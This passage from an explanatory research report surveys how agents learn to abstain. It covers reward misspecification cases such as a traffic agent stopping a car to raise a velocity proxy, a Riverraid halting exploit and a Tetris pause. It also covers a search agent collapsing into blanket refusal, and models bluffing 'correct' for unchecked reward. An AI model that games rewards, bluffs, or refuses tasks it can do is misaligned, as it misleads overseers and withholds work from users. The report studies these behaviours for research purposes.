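An action that always gives the same reward is easy to recognise as safe. To make the task harder, Mohammedalamen and colleagues removed the help action and changed the rewards so that naming digit a earned a + 1 if correct and lost (a + 2)/9 if wrong. A blind guess then loses 0.1 on average whichever digit it names, but higher digits bring larger gains and losses. "Zero" gains 1 or loses 0.22, while "nine" gains 10 or loses 1.22. When shown clothing instead of digits, the more cautious agents chose lower digits. This was caution but not abstention, because every available action named a digit.

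A later experiment restored the option to ask for help and added an input signal showing whether help was available. When it was, asking gave a reward of 0.05, which is better than any wrong answer and worse than any right one. When it wasn't, asking gave a reward of -1.22, the same as the worst mistake. On unfamiliar pictures, the cautious agents asked for help far more often than the others when it was available, and never when it wasn't. Without help, they switched to low digits. They had therefore learned that the safe action depended on whether help was available, rather than learning a fixed rule such as "choose action eleven when the picture looks strange".

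Caution hurt performance on familiar digits more in this task. When each picture was treated alone and help was available, the 1-of-20 agent named the right digit only 84% of the time and asked for help another 10%. Without help, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 99% for the 10-of-10 agent. Presumably it sometimes named a low digit to limit its losses, even when the average network recognised the digit.

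The last task was a simple driving game with a two-lane road and a shoulder on each side. The car could move up to three spaces per step but could see only two ahead. It earned 1 point for each space forward, lost 2 points for each space off the road and lost twice its speed if it hit an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only on the shoulders in training but could also appear on the road in the test.

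The agents that trained against the average prediction drove at full speed almost all the time. The more cautious ones drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute this to disagreement in the ensemble. The agent had never seen an obstacle on the road, but the reward had penalised collisions on the shoulder, and some networks generalised from these to predict that a collision on the road would be costly too. Driving fast still looked best under the average prediction, but not under the lowest ones. Without that penalty, the networks would probably have had little basis for predicting harm, and the agent little reason to slow down.

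Mohammedalamen and colleagues also prove that their method approaches the best k-of-N policy as the number of rounds grows, provided that the agent knows how its actions change the state and is uncertain only about rewards. But the bound is loose. For the digit task, at 100 rounds and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 1.6, although rewards range only from 0 to 1. The policies' rewards levelled off quickly in every run, which is more reassuring. The method also keeps a separate entry for each state and evaluates every policy exactly, so it would need approximations to work on larger problems.

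### Stopping when the value is low

An agent can also abstain sensibly without any measure of uncertainty. For example, under the stopping rule of Davidov and colleagues from the first section, a language model abandons a solution once its estimated chance of being correct falls below a fixed reward for abstaining. A small network estimates this chance from the language model's internal signals. To train the network, Davidov and colleagues collected complete solutions and labelled every partial solution with the final result, 1 if correct and 0 if not.

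Davidov and colleagues prove that with perfect estimates, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, and does strictly better if the value of continuing ever falls below the reward for stopping. It also never does worse than applying the same test once, before the model starts writing. But it can do worse than a rule that waits. Suppose the reward for stopping is 0.5 and the value of continuing is 0.45, but the next step will reveal whether the approach works, moving the value to 0.9 or 0 with equal probability. Under the rule, the model stops now and gets 0.5. Waiting one step before deciding would yield an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The rule doesn't account for this because it calculates the value of continuing as if the model could never stop later. Davidov and colleagues prove it optimal only for a model that already writes the best possible solutions and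 has no penalty for drifting from its starting point.

The rule was good at identifying solutions that would fail. On competition-level maths problems, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model was right 16% of the time. When the researchers set the threshold so that it abandoned 90% of its solutions, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the best alternative they tested. A Qwen model specialised in maths went from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Estimators trained on grade-school problems worked nearly as well on the competition problems, so they had probably learned something more general than the features of one dataset.

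These gains come with a large loss of coverage. Phi-3 solved 16 of 100 problems when it always finished, but only about 6 when it abandoned 90. Abandoning them is worthwhile only if each one is worth at least 0.11 points to the designer, for example because a person or a stronger model takes over. For Qwen, which lost about 34 correct answers per 100 problems, the threshold is 0.38 points.

The rule responds to low estimated value, not to uncertainty. Suppose the payment is 0.5 and there are two partial solutions. The first has an estimate of 0.4, supported by thousands of similar cases. The second has an estimate of 0.6, but the estimator's training data included almost nothing like it. The rule stops the first and continues the second, whereas an agent trained on the worst predictions might abandon both. The rule could react to unfamiliar problems only if unfamiliarity happened to lower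 the estimate, as in the fallback to a constant described in the previous section.

Davidov and colleagues found that adding random noise to the estimates reduced performance gradually. A systematic error on unfamiliar problems would be more serious, because the rule treats an estimate of 0.6 the same way whether or not it is well founded.

### Other ways to trigger abstention

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by the disagreement between whole policies. The learner has records of patients who received one of two treatments and must decide whom to treat in future. It finds the policy that does best on half the data, collects other policies that do almost as well, and allows abstention only where one of these differs from the best policy. It then uses the other half to choose among the resulting policies. Abstaining is scored as the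 average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus, p.

With the bonus, the gap between the learned policy and the best non-abstaining one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, compared with a guarantee of only 1/√n without it. A hundred times more data reduces the bound by a factor of about 100 with the bonus and 10 without it. Part of this improvement comes from the scoring, since only the abstaining policy receives the bonus. If one treatment beats the other by less than 2p, abstaining scores higher than the better treatment, however certain the learner is about which is better.

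Sawarni and colleagues give the bonus a second interpretation. Suppose that outcomes after deployment may differ from the records by up to α on average, and that abstaining means choosing a treatment at random. The policy with the best worst-case result is then the one that maximises the score with a bonus of α/2. In this setting, the two explanations of abstention with which this report began, a reward for inaction and caution about what the agent doesn't know, are therefore mathematically equivalent. They differ only in the designer's reason for choosing the size of the bonus.

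In tests on simulated data, a related procedure replaced each abstention with an existing baseline policy and adopted the new policy only if it passed a statistical test. With at least 1,000 records, this procedure improved on the baseline more often than the alternatives did. With 500 or fewer, simply testing the best-looking policy worked better.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study cases where a single mistake can be catastrophic. Their agent can abstain, which earns 0, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy works at one central, familiar point and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent always abstains outside a trusted region around that point. It divides the region into small cubes and follows the policy in each one until it has strong evidence that doing so there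 is harmful.

When this agent doesn't know how an action will turn out, it tries the action inside the region, because the possible loss there is limited, and abstains outside it. Since abstaining gives the agent no information about what acting would have done, it never finds out whether acting outside the region would have been better.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution of this kind is necessary. If the average distance of inputs from the familiar point is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first input has an infinite expected loss under some rewards. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall per decision shrinks to zero if every input is far from the familiar point. Acting might always earn 1 or might be disastrous, and the agent can't find out which without risking the disaster. For any fixed distribution of inputs, their algorithm's average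 shortfall does shrink to zero, but slowly when the input has many dimensions. In their simulations with extreme inputs, a standard algorithm that explores optimistically accumulated large losses, which theirs avoided by abstaining.

### Which part is learned?

All four methods learn something from data that affects when the agent abstains, but each also depends on choices that the designer makes.

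| Method | Estimated from data | Chosen by the designer | What leads to abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammedalamen and colleagues | The reward of each action, with the spread of predictions | k and N, the payment for help, whether pictures count singly or together | Disagreement about the reward for acting |
| Davidov and colleagues | The probability that the final answer is correct | The payment, or a target share of abandoned solutions | A low estimate |
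| Sawarni and colleagues | Which policies do almost as well as the best | The bonus and the set of policies to consider | Disagreement among good policies |
| Liaw and Plaut | The average reward in each cube | The distance measure, L, the noise level and the size of the trusted region | Distance, or evidence of harm |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues have the strongest case for saying that their agent learned to be cautious. It discovered that the eleventh action was reliable, that it was reliable only when the signal was on, and that driving slowly limited the damage from a collision. Nobody labelled an action as safe or an image as strange. They contrast this with methods that require the designer to list the dangerous states in advance, and their experiments support that contrast.

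The agent's aversion to uncertainty, however, came from the instruction to train against the worst predictions, not from learning. The 10-of-10 agent had the same networks and experience but rarely asked for help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues say the practitioner should choose k and N to suit the application. The agent could not have worked out the right level of caution for itself, because it never received a reward in an unfamiliar situation and so never found out whether its caution had helped.

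Reward alone can teach an agent to abstain on unfamiliar inputs if the training data include some, as it did for the language model of Kang, Wallace and colleagues. But what the agent learns is only as good as the reward. A robust objective has the same limitation, because the ensemble learns its predictions, including the value of asking for help, from the designer's rewards.

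## When does doing nothing earn the most proxy reward?

An agent can learn to do nothing when its proxy reward gives inaction a higher score than doing the task, which designers seldom intend. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a clear case from a traffic simulation, in which the agent learned to stop a car even though the reward seemed to encourage fast travel.

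### A car that stops instead of merging

In the simulation, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Most follow a standard model of human driving, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the acceleration of the autonomous ones. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes and gentler acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the average velocity of all the cars, which seems like a very similar measure.

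Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on a proxy reward, the average velocity of the cars. The smaller networks merged the autonomous car onto the highway, which slowed traffic slightly. The larger ones stopped it on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered it, no longer had to slow down, so the average velocity rose. But the average commute became much longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

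In an invented example, ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and all eleven travel at 20 metres per second, the average speed, which is the proxy, is 20. If it stops and the other ten speed up to 23, the average is 230/11, or about 20.9. Stopping increases the proxy whenever the other cars each gain more than 2 metres per second. The average counts the stopped car as one slow vehicle among eleven, no matter how long its passengers wait.

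The experiments covered nine proxies in four environments and varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and with four of those it fell suddenly as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these switches phase transitions, and the stopped car is one of them. Stopping the car was not universal even under the velocity proxy. Of the 23 policies that one of the researchers could clearly label, 7 were problematic.

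Uncertainty probably doesn't explain why the agents stopped. If they stopped because they predicted badly, less capable agents should stop more often, but the stopping appeared in the larger networks, which also earned more proxy reward. It is less clear why the small networks didn't find the same policy, since standing still seems easy to represent.

In most of the tasks, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated even where hacking occurred. The velocity proxy was the exception, with a negative correlation, so comparing the two rewards on a few sample runs might have exposed the problem. Comparing behaviour was less informative. Pan and colleagues built three detectors that measured how much a policy's actions differed from those of a small, trusted policy. For the velocity proxy, two of them ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, compared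 with 50% for guessing, and the third did so 71% of the time.

### Pausing, halting and ending early

Another of their agents flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The proxy rewarded it for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. This proxy mostly worked, because larger networks flew better and reached more checkpoints, which earn points. But some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level. The simulator kept running, so they collected the proxy reward for surviving without shooting.

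An agent can also avoid losses by ending a task early. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) cites a game-playing agent that died on purpose before a level in which points were initially harder to score. The paper's own experiments produced a different kind of inaction in Q-learning agents trained on small grids. These agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty for side effects. The penalty measured how much an action changed the agent's ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals, compared with doing nothing, so doing nothing incurred no penalty.

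Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue those other goals. The penalty, which was meant to make the agent careful, treated this as a total loss of ability. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, where λ is the weight on the penalty. At the default weight of 0.67, finishing still earned 0.33. At weights above 1, the reward for finishing was negative, and the agent never finished. A separate score, hidden from the agent, gave 1 for reaching the goal and −2 for causing the side effect that the task was designed to test. On that score, idling was better than finishing with the side effect but worse than finishing without it.

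In a frequently retold story, a program playing Tetris paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and never resumed. The program, written by a hobbyist, used no reinforcement learning. It inferred its objectives from a recording of a person playing, by looking for values in the game's memory that tended to increase. It then searched through sequences of button presses from saved positions and played the beginning of whichever scored best. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly and cleared no lines before pausing. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames until one of its random plans scored well, then resumed and killed three monsters. Internal counters such as the position in the music kept rising during a pause, and the program probably counted this as progress. The Tetris pause shows that a score can favour inaction, but because the program found it by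 looking ahead, it is not evidence about what training teaches an agent.

### A search agent that stops answering

In all these cases, inaction earned reward by accident, but language-model developers sometimes reward it on purpose to discourage made-up answers. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to search Wikipedia and answer questions that each required combining several facts. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and replying "not enough information" earned a fixed abstention reward.

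In one set of runs, reinforcement learning began directly from the Qwen model, which the paper calls "training from scratch". In the other, the model first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. After this step, it already answered 53% of the test questions correctly.

| Starting point | Abstention reward | Abstained | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
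| From scratch | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| From scratch | 0.20 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Supervised start | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Supervised start | 0.20 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Supervised start | 0.40 | 33.8% | 46.9% | 70.8% |
| Supervised start | 0.80 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |

Since wrong answers aren't penalized, the abstention threshold equals the abstention reward. At a reward of 0.05, an ideal agent would answer any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right. The agent trained from scratch instead abstained on almost everything.

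Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic reward hacking, but it differs from the traffic case, where stopping the car earned more proxy reward than merging. Here, always abstaining earns only 0.05 per question, while the agent trained without an abstention reward would have earned about 0.49 under the same scoring. Abstaining was better only than the answers the agent could give early in training, and the agent never progressed beyond it.

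The starting point also mattered when Zhang and colleagues removed the abstention reward and mixed unanswerable questions into the training data. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, but the agent that started with supervised training abstained on only 1.8%.

A fixed reward for abstaining doesn't always make an agent stop answering. *BAPO* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen search agent that received 0.5 for saying "I don't know" and did so on 53.1% of questions. That is still excessive, and the paper also classes it as reward hacking.

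### Why 0.05 is enough

The size of the abstention reward may have mattered so little because of how GRPO scales rewards. The standard version divides each response's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Consider a group of eight responses with one abstention, which earns a, and seven wrong answers, which earn 0:

1. The average reward is a/8.
2. The abstention is 7a/8 above the average, and each wrong answer is a/8 below it.
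3. The standard deviation is √7 × a/8.
4. Dividing gives the abstention an advantage of 7/√7 = √7, or about 2.65, and each wrong answer −0.38.

The abstention reward a cancels out, so a reward of 0.05 pushes the agent toward abstaining as strongly as a reward of 0.5. (Some programs compute the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives 2.47. Many also add a tiny constant to the divisor, which matters only when a is tiny.) Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16, so a lone abstention among wrong answers would have had an advantage of √15, or about 3.87.

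A single right answer changes this. If the eight responses are one right answer, six wrong ones and an abstention worth 0.05, the right answer has an advantage of 2.64 and the abstention has an advantage of −0.25, so the update discourages abstaining. A larger abstention reward of 0.5 would still be above the group's average. Whether a small abstention reward is harmless therefore depends on how often the agent's attempts include a right answer.

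Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, so that seven attempts all fail 48% of the time. The abstention's advantage, averaged over all possible outcomes, is about +1.1, so training favours abstaining. Without the division by the spread, the average would be about −0.04, and training would favour answering, as Chow's rule recommends. For a group with one abstention among eight responses, the division raises the break-even success rate from 0.05 to about 0.24.

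The process also reinforces itself. As the agent abstains more often, it makes fewer attempts, so more groups contain no right answer. A group with only abstentions produces almost no update. A supervised start protects against this because about half of the attempts are right from the beginning, and most groups contain something better than an abstention.

This explanation is an inference from the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the groups changed during the collapse, and their training also rewarded good citations, which the calculation leaves out. They attribute the collapse to "lazy refusal", since abstaining is much easier than completing a multi-step search. Both explanations could be right. They had also removed the KL penalty that would have kept the agent near the starting model, to encourage exploration.

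### Tying the reward to difficulty

Their remedy is to give each question its own abstention reward. They first run a version of the model that doesn't abstain and estimate its probability of success p on each training question. The basic reward for abstaining is then

1 − p^γ,

with p set to 0.05 if the estimate is lower. The exponent γ, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lower values make abstention less attractive.

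| Estimated success | Reward at γ = 1 | Reward at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Abstaining earns more expected reward than answering when p is below 0.5 with γ = 1, or below about 0.25 with γ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues compare the abstention reward with p^γ, but these thresholds compare it with p, the expected reward for answering, because a right answer still earns 1. The agent can't increase these basic rewards by failing on purpose, since they are calculated from estimates made in advance.

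A second adjustment changes the reward for abstaining based on how often the agent abstains. The training program calculates an expected abstention rate for each batch of questions and compares it with the actual rate. It lowers the reward when the actual rate is above the expected one, down to −1 when every response is an abstention, and raises the reward when the actual rate is below it. For example, if the expected rate is 20%, the reward for abstaining on a question with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 falls to zero once the actual rate reaches about 29%. The program smooths these changes over several steps so that random fluctuations don't move the reward.

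The thermostat probably prevents the collapse. In a group where every answer is wrong, any positive abstention reward gives the same push toward abstaining, and the basic formula gives the largest rewards on the questions where such groups are most common. Once the thermostat makes the reward negative, a lone abstention in a group of eight has an advantage of −2.65 instead of +2.65. Zhang and colleagues did not test the two adjustments separately, so this too is an inference. *BAPO*, which adjusts its reward by stage of training and by question, provides indirect support. Removing both of its adjustments raised abstention from 16.8% to 35.2% and lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 37.8%.

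With γ = 0.2, the agent trained from scratch no longer collapsed. It abstained on 24.6% of the questions and got 45.9% of all questions right, or 59.1% of those it answered. The agent given the supervised start abstained on 19.2% and got 52.9% of all questions right, or 66.2% of those it answered.

The main benefit of the adjusted reward is that it makes training from scratch work. The improvement is smaller when compared with a fixed reward after a supervised start. The fixed-reward 0.20 run is best compared with the adjusted run at γ = 0.25, because the two abstained about equally often (23.9% and 22.5%). The adjusted agent got 50.9% of all questions right, compared with 48.8%, and 66.4% of those it answered, compared with 64.9%. These gains are useful, but small enough that repeated training runs would be needed to confirm them.

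Zhang and colleagues tested the method with only one model on one kind of task, and γ still needs tuning. Estimating success on every training question takes extra computation, and the estimates may become outdated as the agent improves. The abstention rate settled within 20 to 30 training steps, but the thermostat pushes it toward a target, so its stability is weak evidence that the agent has learned its own limits. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the agent might abstain more on topics where language models already do poorly, such as minority cultures.

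### Telling it apart from uncertainty

Three tests help separate abstention caused by the reward from abstention caused by uncertainty, and the results of Zhang and colleagues allow a rough version of each.

Varying the abstention reward while keeping the questions the same shows whether the reward affects abstention, but an effect doesn't rule out a role for uncertainty. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' cautious agents also asked for help more often when the reward for asking was higher. The size of the change is more informative. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.05 should affect only questions with a success rate below 5%, yet in the runs from scratch it raised abstention from 1.7% to 99.9%. Doubt about individual questions can't plausibly explain such a large increase.

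With the abstention reward held fixed, an agent that weighs its chances should abstain more on questions it is likely to get wrong. The agent trained from scratch with a reward of 0.05 instead abstained on at least 99.9% of the questions in all three test sets, regardless of difficulty. The sets did differ in difficulty, since the version without an abstention reward got 28% right on the hardest set and 64% on the easiest.

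The results after the supervised start are harder to interpret:

| Test set | Right without an abstention reward | Abstained with a reward of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 39.2% | 19.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1% | 40.0% |
| HotpotQA | 67.4% | 12.1% |

The agent abstained twice as often on 2WikiMultiHopQA as on MuSiQue, even though it answered 2WikiMultiHopQA questions more accurately. This could be a mistake, or 2WikiMultiHopQA could contain many questions that the agent almost always gets wrong, despite the higher average. Grouping questions by their individual success rates would test this, but it could show only that the agent responds to its chance of answering correctly. To find out whether the agent also responds to uncertainty, an experimenter would have to compare familiar and unfamiliar questions with the same success rate.

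The most direct test of whether an agent abstains on tasks it can do is to remove the option to abstain and see how it does on the questions it declined. The published averages allow a cruder estimate. After the supervised start, an abstention reward of 0.20 increased abstention by 22.7 percentage points and reduced correct answers by 6.4 points. If the agents trained with and without the reward were otherwise equally good, the one without it got about 28% of the newly declined questions right. Declining them for 0.20 therefore earned slightly less proxy reward than answering them. With an abstention reward of 0.40, the same calculation gives about 25%, so abstaining earned more proxy reward than answering, whether or not the designer wanted the agent to abstain.

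The traffic agent also fails this check, since the car could merge when smaller networks controlled it. But removing the option to abstain could be misleading for an agent that collapsed early in training. Such an agent may never have learned to search properly, so it would probably answer badly, making its abstention look justified. A fairer comparison is with an agent trained from the same starting point without the abstention reward. In this case, that agent answered 49% of the questions correctly.

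## Which rewards teach a language model to abstain, and which teach it to guess?

The usual reward for training reasoning models gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, as in an exam with no penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues argued that this kind of grading is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence.

Researchers have since changed the reward in two main ways. Some give points for "I don't know" only on questions they have labelled unanswerable. Others allow it on any question and subtract points for errors, so abstaining makes sense whenever the model is likely to be wrong.

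### What right-or-wrong training does

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much the usual reward reduces abstention. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, including word problems with missing information.

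Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained on 1% or less after training. All the training problems had answers, so the model never lost reward by abstaining on an unanswerable one. It learned that "I don't know" earns nothing on answerable problems, and so abstained less on unanswerable ones too.

To fix this, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to write these versions, for example by deleting a condition or making a number vague. Abstention on the unanswerable word problems rose from 8% to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, reached only 4% and abstained reliably only once unanswerable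 problems made up 30% of the training data.

The repair reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school maths and from 57% to 50% on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, although that test has only 40 questions. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

Adding unanswerable problems to training works like raising the reward for abstaining, even though the reward itself stays the same. Suppose the model thinks that a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and that it would solve the problem with probability p if an answer exists. "I don't know" then earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so the model should answer only when p is above u/(1 − u). If it can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, u is the share of unanswerable problems in training. At 10%, the model should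 answer only when p is above 0.11. At 30%, the threshold rises to 0.43, and at 50% the model should never answer.

The labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes correct, so some "unanswerable" problems may have had answers that earned the model no credit.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty. Their main evidence is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training on maths alone, abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. But they tested no answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The maths results are more convincing because the same model still solved most of the sound problems, so it could evidently tell them from broken ones. That ability is different from knowing its own limits, because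 even a perfect mathematician should abstain when a problem is missing a necessary condition.

### When abstaining on a sound question costs more than an error

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also relied on labels, but they wanted the model to explain what was missing. They first had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model imitate worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on a mix of problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On unanswerable problems, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation correctly identified what was missing. On answerable problems, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned −1.

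A model that recognises a problem as sound but too hard should therefore guess. Suppose its explanations pass the check 80% of the time, so abstaining on an unanswerable problem earns an average reward of 0.86. On a problem it has no hope of solving, abstaining has the higher expected reward only if the model is at least 54% sure that no answer exists. On a problem it would solve half the time, it needs to be 64% sure. A designer who wants fewer made-up answers would probably object to this incentive to guess.

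The penalty did reduce needless abstention. Training without it raised abstention on the answerable test questions from 20.4% to 36.2% and lowered the share answered correctly from 57.2% to 46.1%. It also raised abstention on the unanswerable questions from 68.1% to 82.4%. When Liang and colleagues left unanswerable problems out of reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 67.5% but abstention on unanswerable questions fell to 4.4%. That run began from a model that had been trained to imitate examples of abstention, so the reward had largely erased what the model learned from them.

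### One threshold for every question

TruthRL, a method that Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses no labels for unanswerable questions. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This sets the abstention threshold at a 0.5 probability of being right, whether a question is about a drug dose or a film. A designer who worries more about errors on drug doses has to increase the penalty for wrong answers to those questions.

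Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. For each question, their method, also called TIAR, calculates the share of attempted answers that are right among the eight responses GRPO samples. They argue that the reward for abstaining should be 1 − 2p, where p is that share, so it ranges from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

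This objection seems mistaken, because difficulty already enters the decision through p. The new value doesn't move the threshold either. Answering is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average and abstaining 1 − 2p, and the two are equal at p = 0.5, as before. The difference between them is twice as large, so the change strengthens the push toward the better choice without changing which choice is better. (The difficulty-based reward of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, can lower the threshold.)

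TIAR's actual algorithm adds 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage after GRPO has compared the rewards within the group. In a group with two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions, for example, the average reward is −0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each abstention an advantage of about 0.30. TIAR then adds 0.33. With four right answers and two wrong ones, both numbers are negative. The two terms always have the same sign because both depend on whether wrong answers outnumber right ones.

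One reason to make the adjustment afterwards is that higher rewards for abstaining on a hard question raise the group's average, which makes a rare right answer stand out less. When Pan and colleagues put the changed value directly into the reward, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

TIAR itself showed no clear benefit. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TruthRL's reward, with and without the adjustment, and scored both versions on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Their main score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. TIAR did better on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would give, and average accuracy was 72.6% with it and 72.7% without it. Each result comes from a single training run. A version with 0.3 of the adjustment did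 worse than both the full version and the one without it. Pan and colleagues think that a small adjustment destabilises training, but chance differences between runs could also explain the result.

### What a higher abstention reward changes

Jha and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the medical questions they gave Granite. The table includes those runs alongside the others. The studies used different tests, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. A dash means the study gives no figure.

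| Training | Model | Reward: right / wrong / "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, sound problems only | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1 / 0 / 0 | 90% | – | – | 8% |
| The same, 10% unanswerable | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1 / 0 / 0, or 1 for "I don't know" if unanswerable | 85% | – | – | 85% |
| TruthRL, run by Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 / −1 / 0 | 90.3% | – | – | 65.5% |
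| TIAR | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 / −1 / 0, then adjusted | 91.7% | – | – | 63.8% |
| Liang and colleagues, no penalty | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 / 0 / 0, or up to 1 for "I don't know" if unanswerable | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| The same, full penalty | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 / 0 / −1, or up to 1 for "I don't know" if unanswerable | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Jha and colleagues | Qwen-3-4B | 1 / −1 / −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% | – |
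| The same | Qwen-3-4B | 1 / −1 / −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | – |
| The same | Qwen-3-4B | 1 / −1 / 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | – |
| The same | Qwen-3-4B | 1 / −1 / 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | – |
| The same | Granite-3.3-2B | 1 / −1 / −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | – |
| The same | Granite-3.3-2B | 1 / −1 / 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | – |

The first four rows use grade-school or similar word problems. For the runs by Liang and colleagues, the share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions.

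The Qwen model seems to have been fairly good at abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. When the reward for "I don't know" rose from 0 to 0.3, its right answers fell by 7.7 percentage points and its wrong answers by 16.7. If the two runs were otherwise equally good, it would have got about 32% of the newly declined questions right, compared with 67% of the questions it answered at a reward of 0. Granite was less selective. When the reward rose from −0.25 to 0, its right answers fell by 31 points and its wrong answers by 40, so it would have got about 44% of the newly declined questions right, compared with 50% of the questions it answered at −0.25. These estimates are rough because the test set was small.

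The model's starting point can matter as much as the reward. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions after reinforcement learning alone. When it was trained before reinforcement learning to imitate a dataset in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced by "I don't know", it abstained on 73%. When the replaced answers were instead those to questions it had got wrong, it abstained on only 7%. Jha and colleagues had expected this last version to work best, since it ties abstention to the model's own mistakes. They blame too many "I don't know" answers after the imitation step (about 60%), but that explanation fits poorly with a final rate of 7%.

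On open-ended maths problems, reinforcement learning alone didn't teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it said "I don't know" on 0.03% of the problems, so only about one group of eight responses in 400 contained an abstention for the reward to reinforce. Imitating examples first did produce abstentions, but it made the model worse at maths. Granite got 66% of the problems right without the imitation step and 35% or less with it. Even on the problems it chose to answer, it was right only 57% of the time after imitating the random replacements.

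### When bluffing earns more than trying

The starting point also matters because a model can get better at the task while it learns whether to attempt it. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this in a more general setting, where one response earns a guaranteed reward without being checked and the other earns a reward only if it passes a check.

In one task, a model reads a short Python program and says whether it is correct. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker runs the program to confirm this. If it says "correct", it earns a fixed reward b without any check. The program's hidden tests could have exposed the bugs, but the researchers left them out of the reward to imitate bugs that tests miss. On a buggy program, answering "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt to find a failing input earns r if the input works, which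 happens with probability p.

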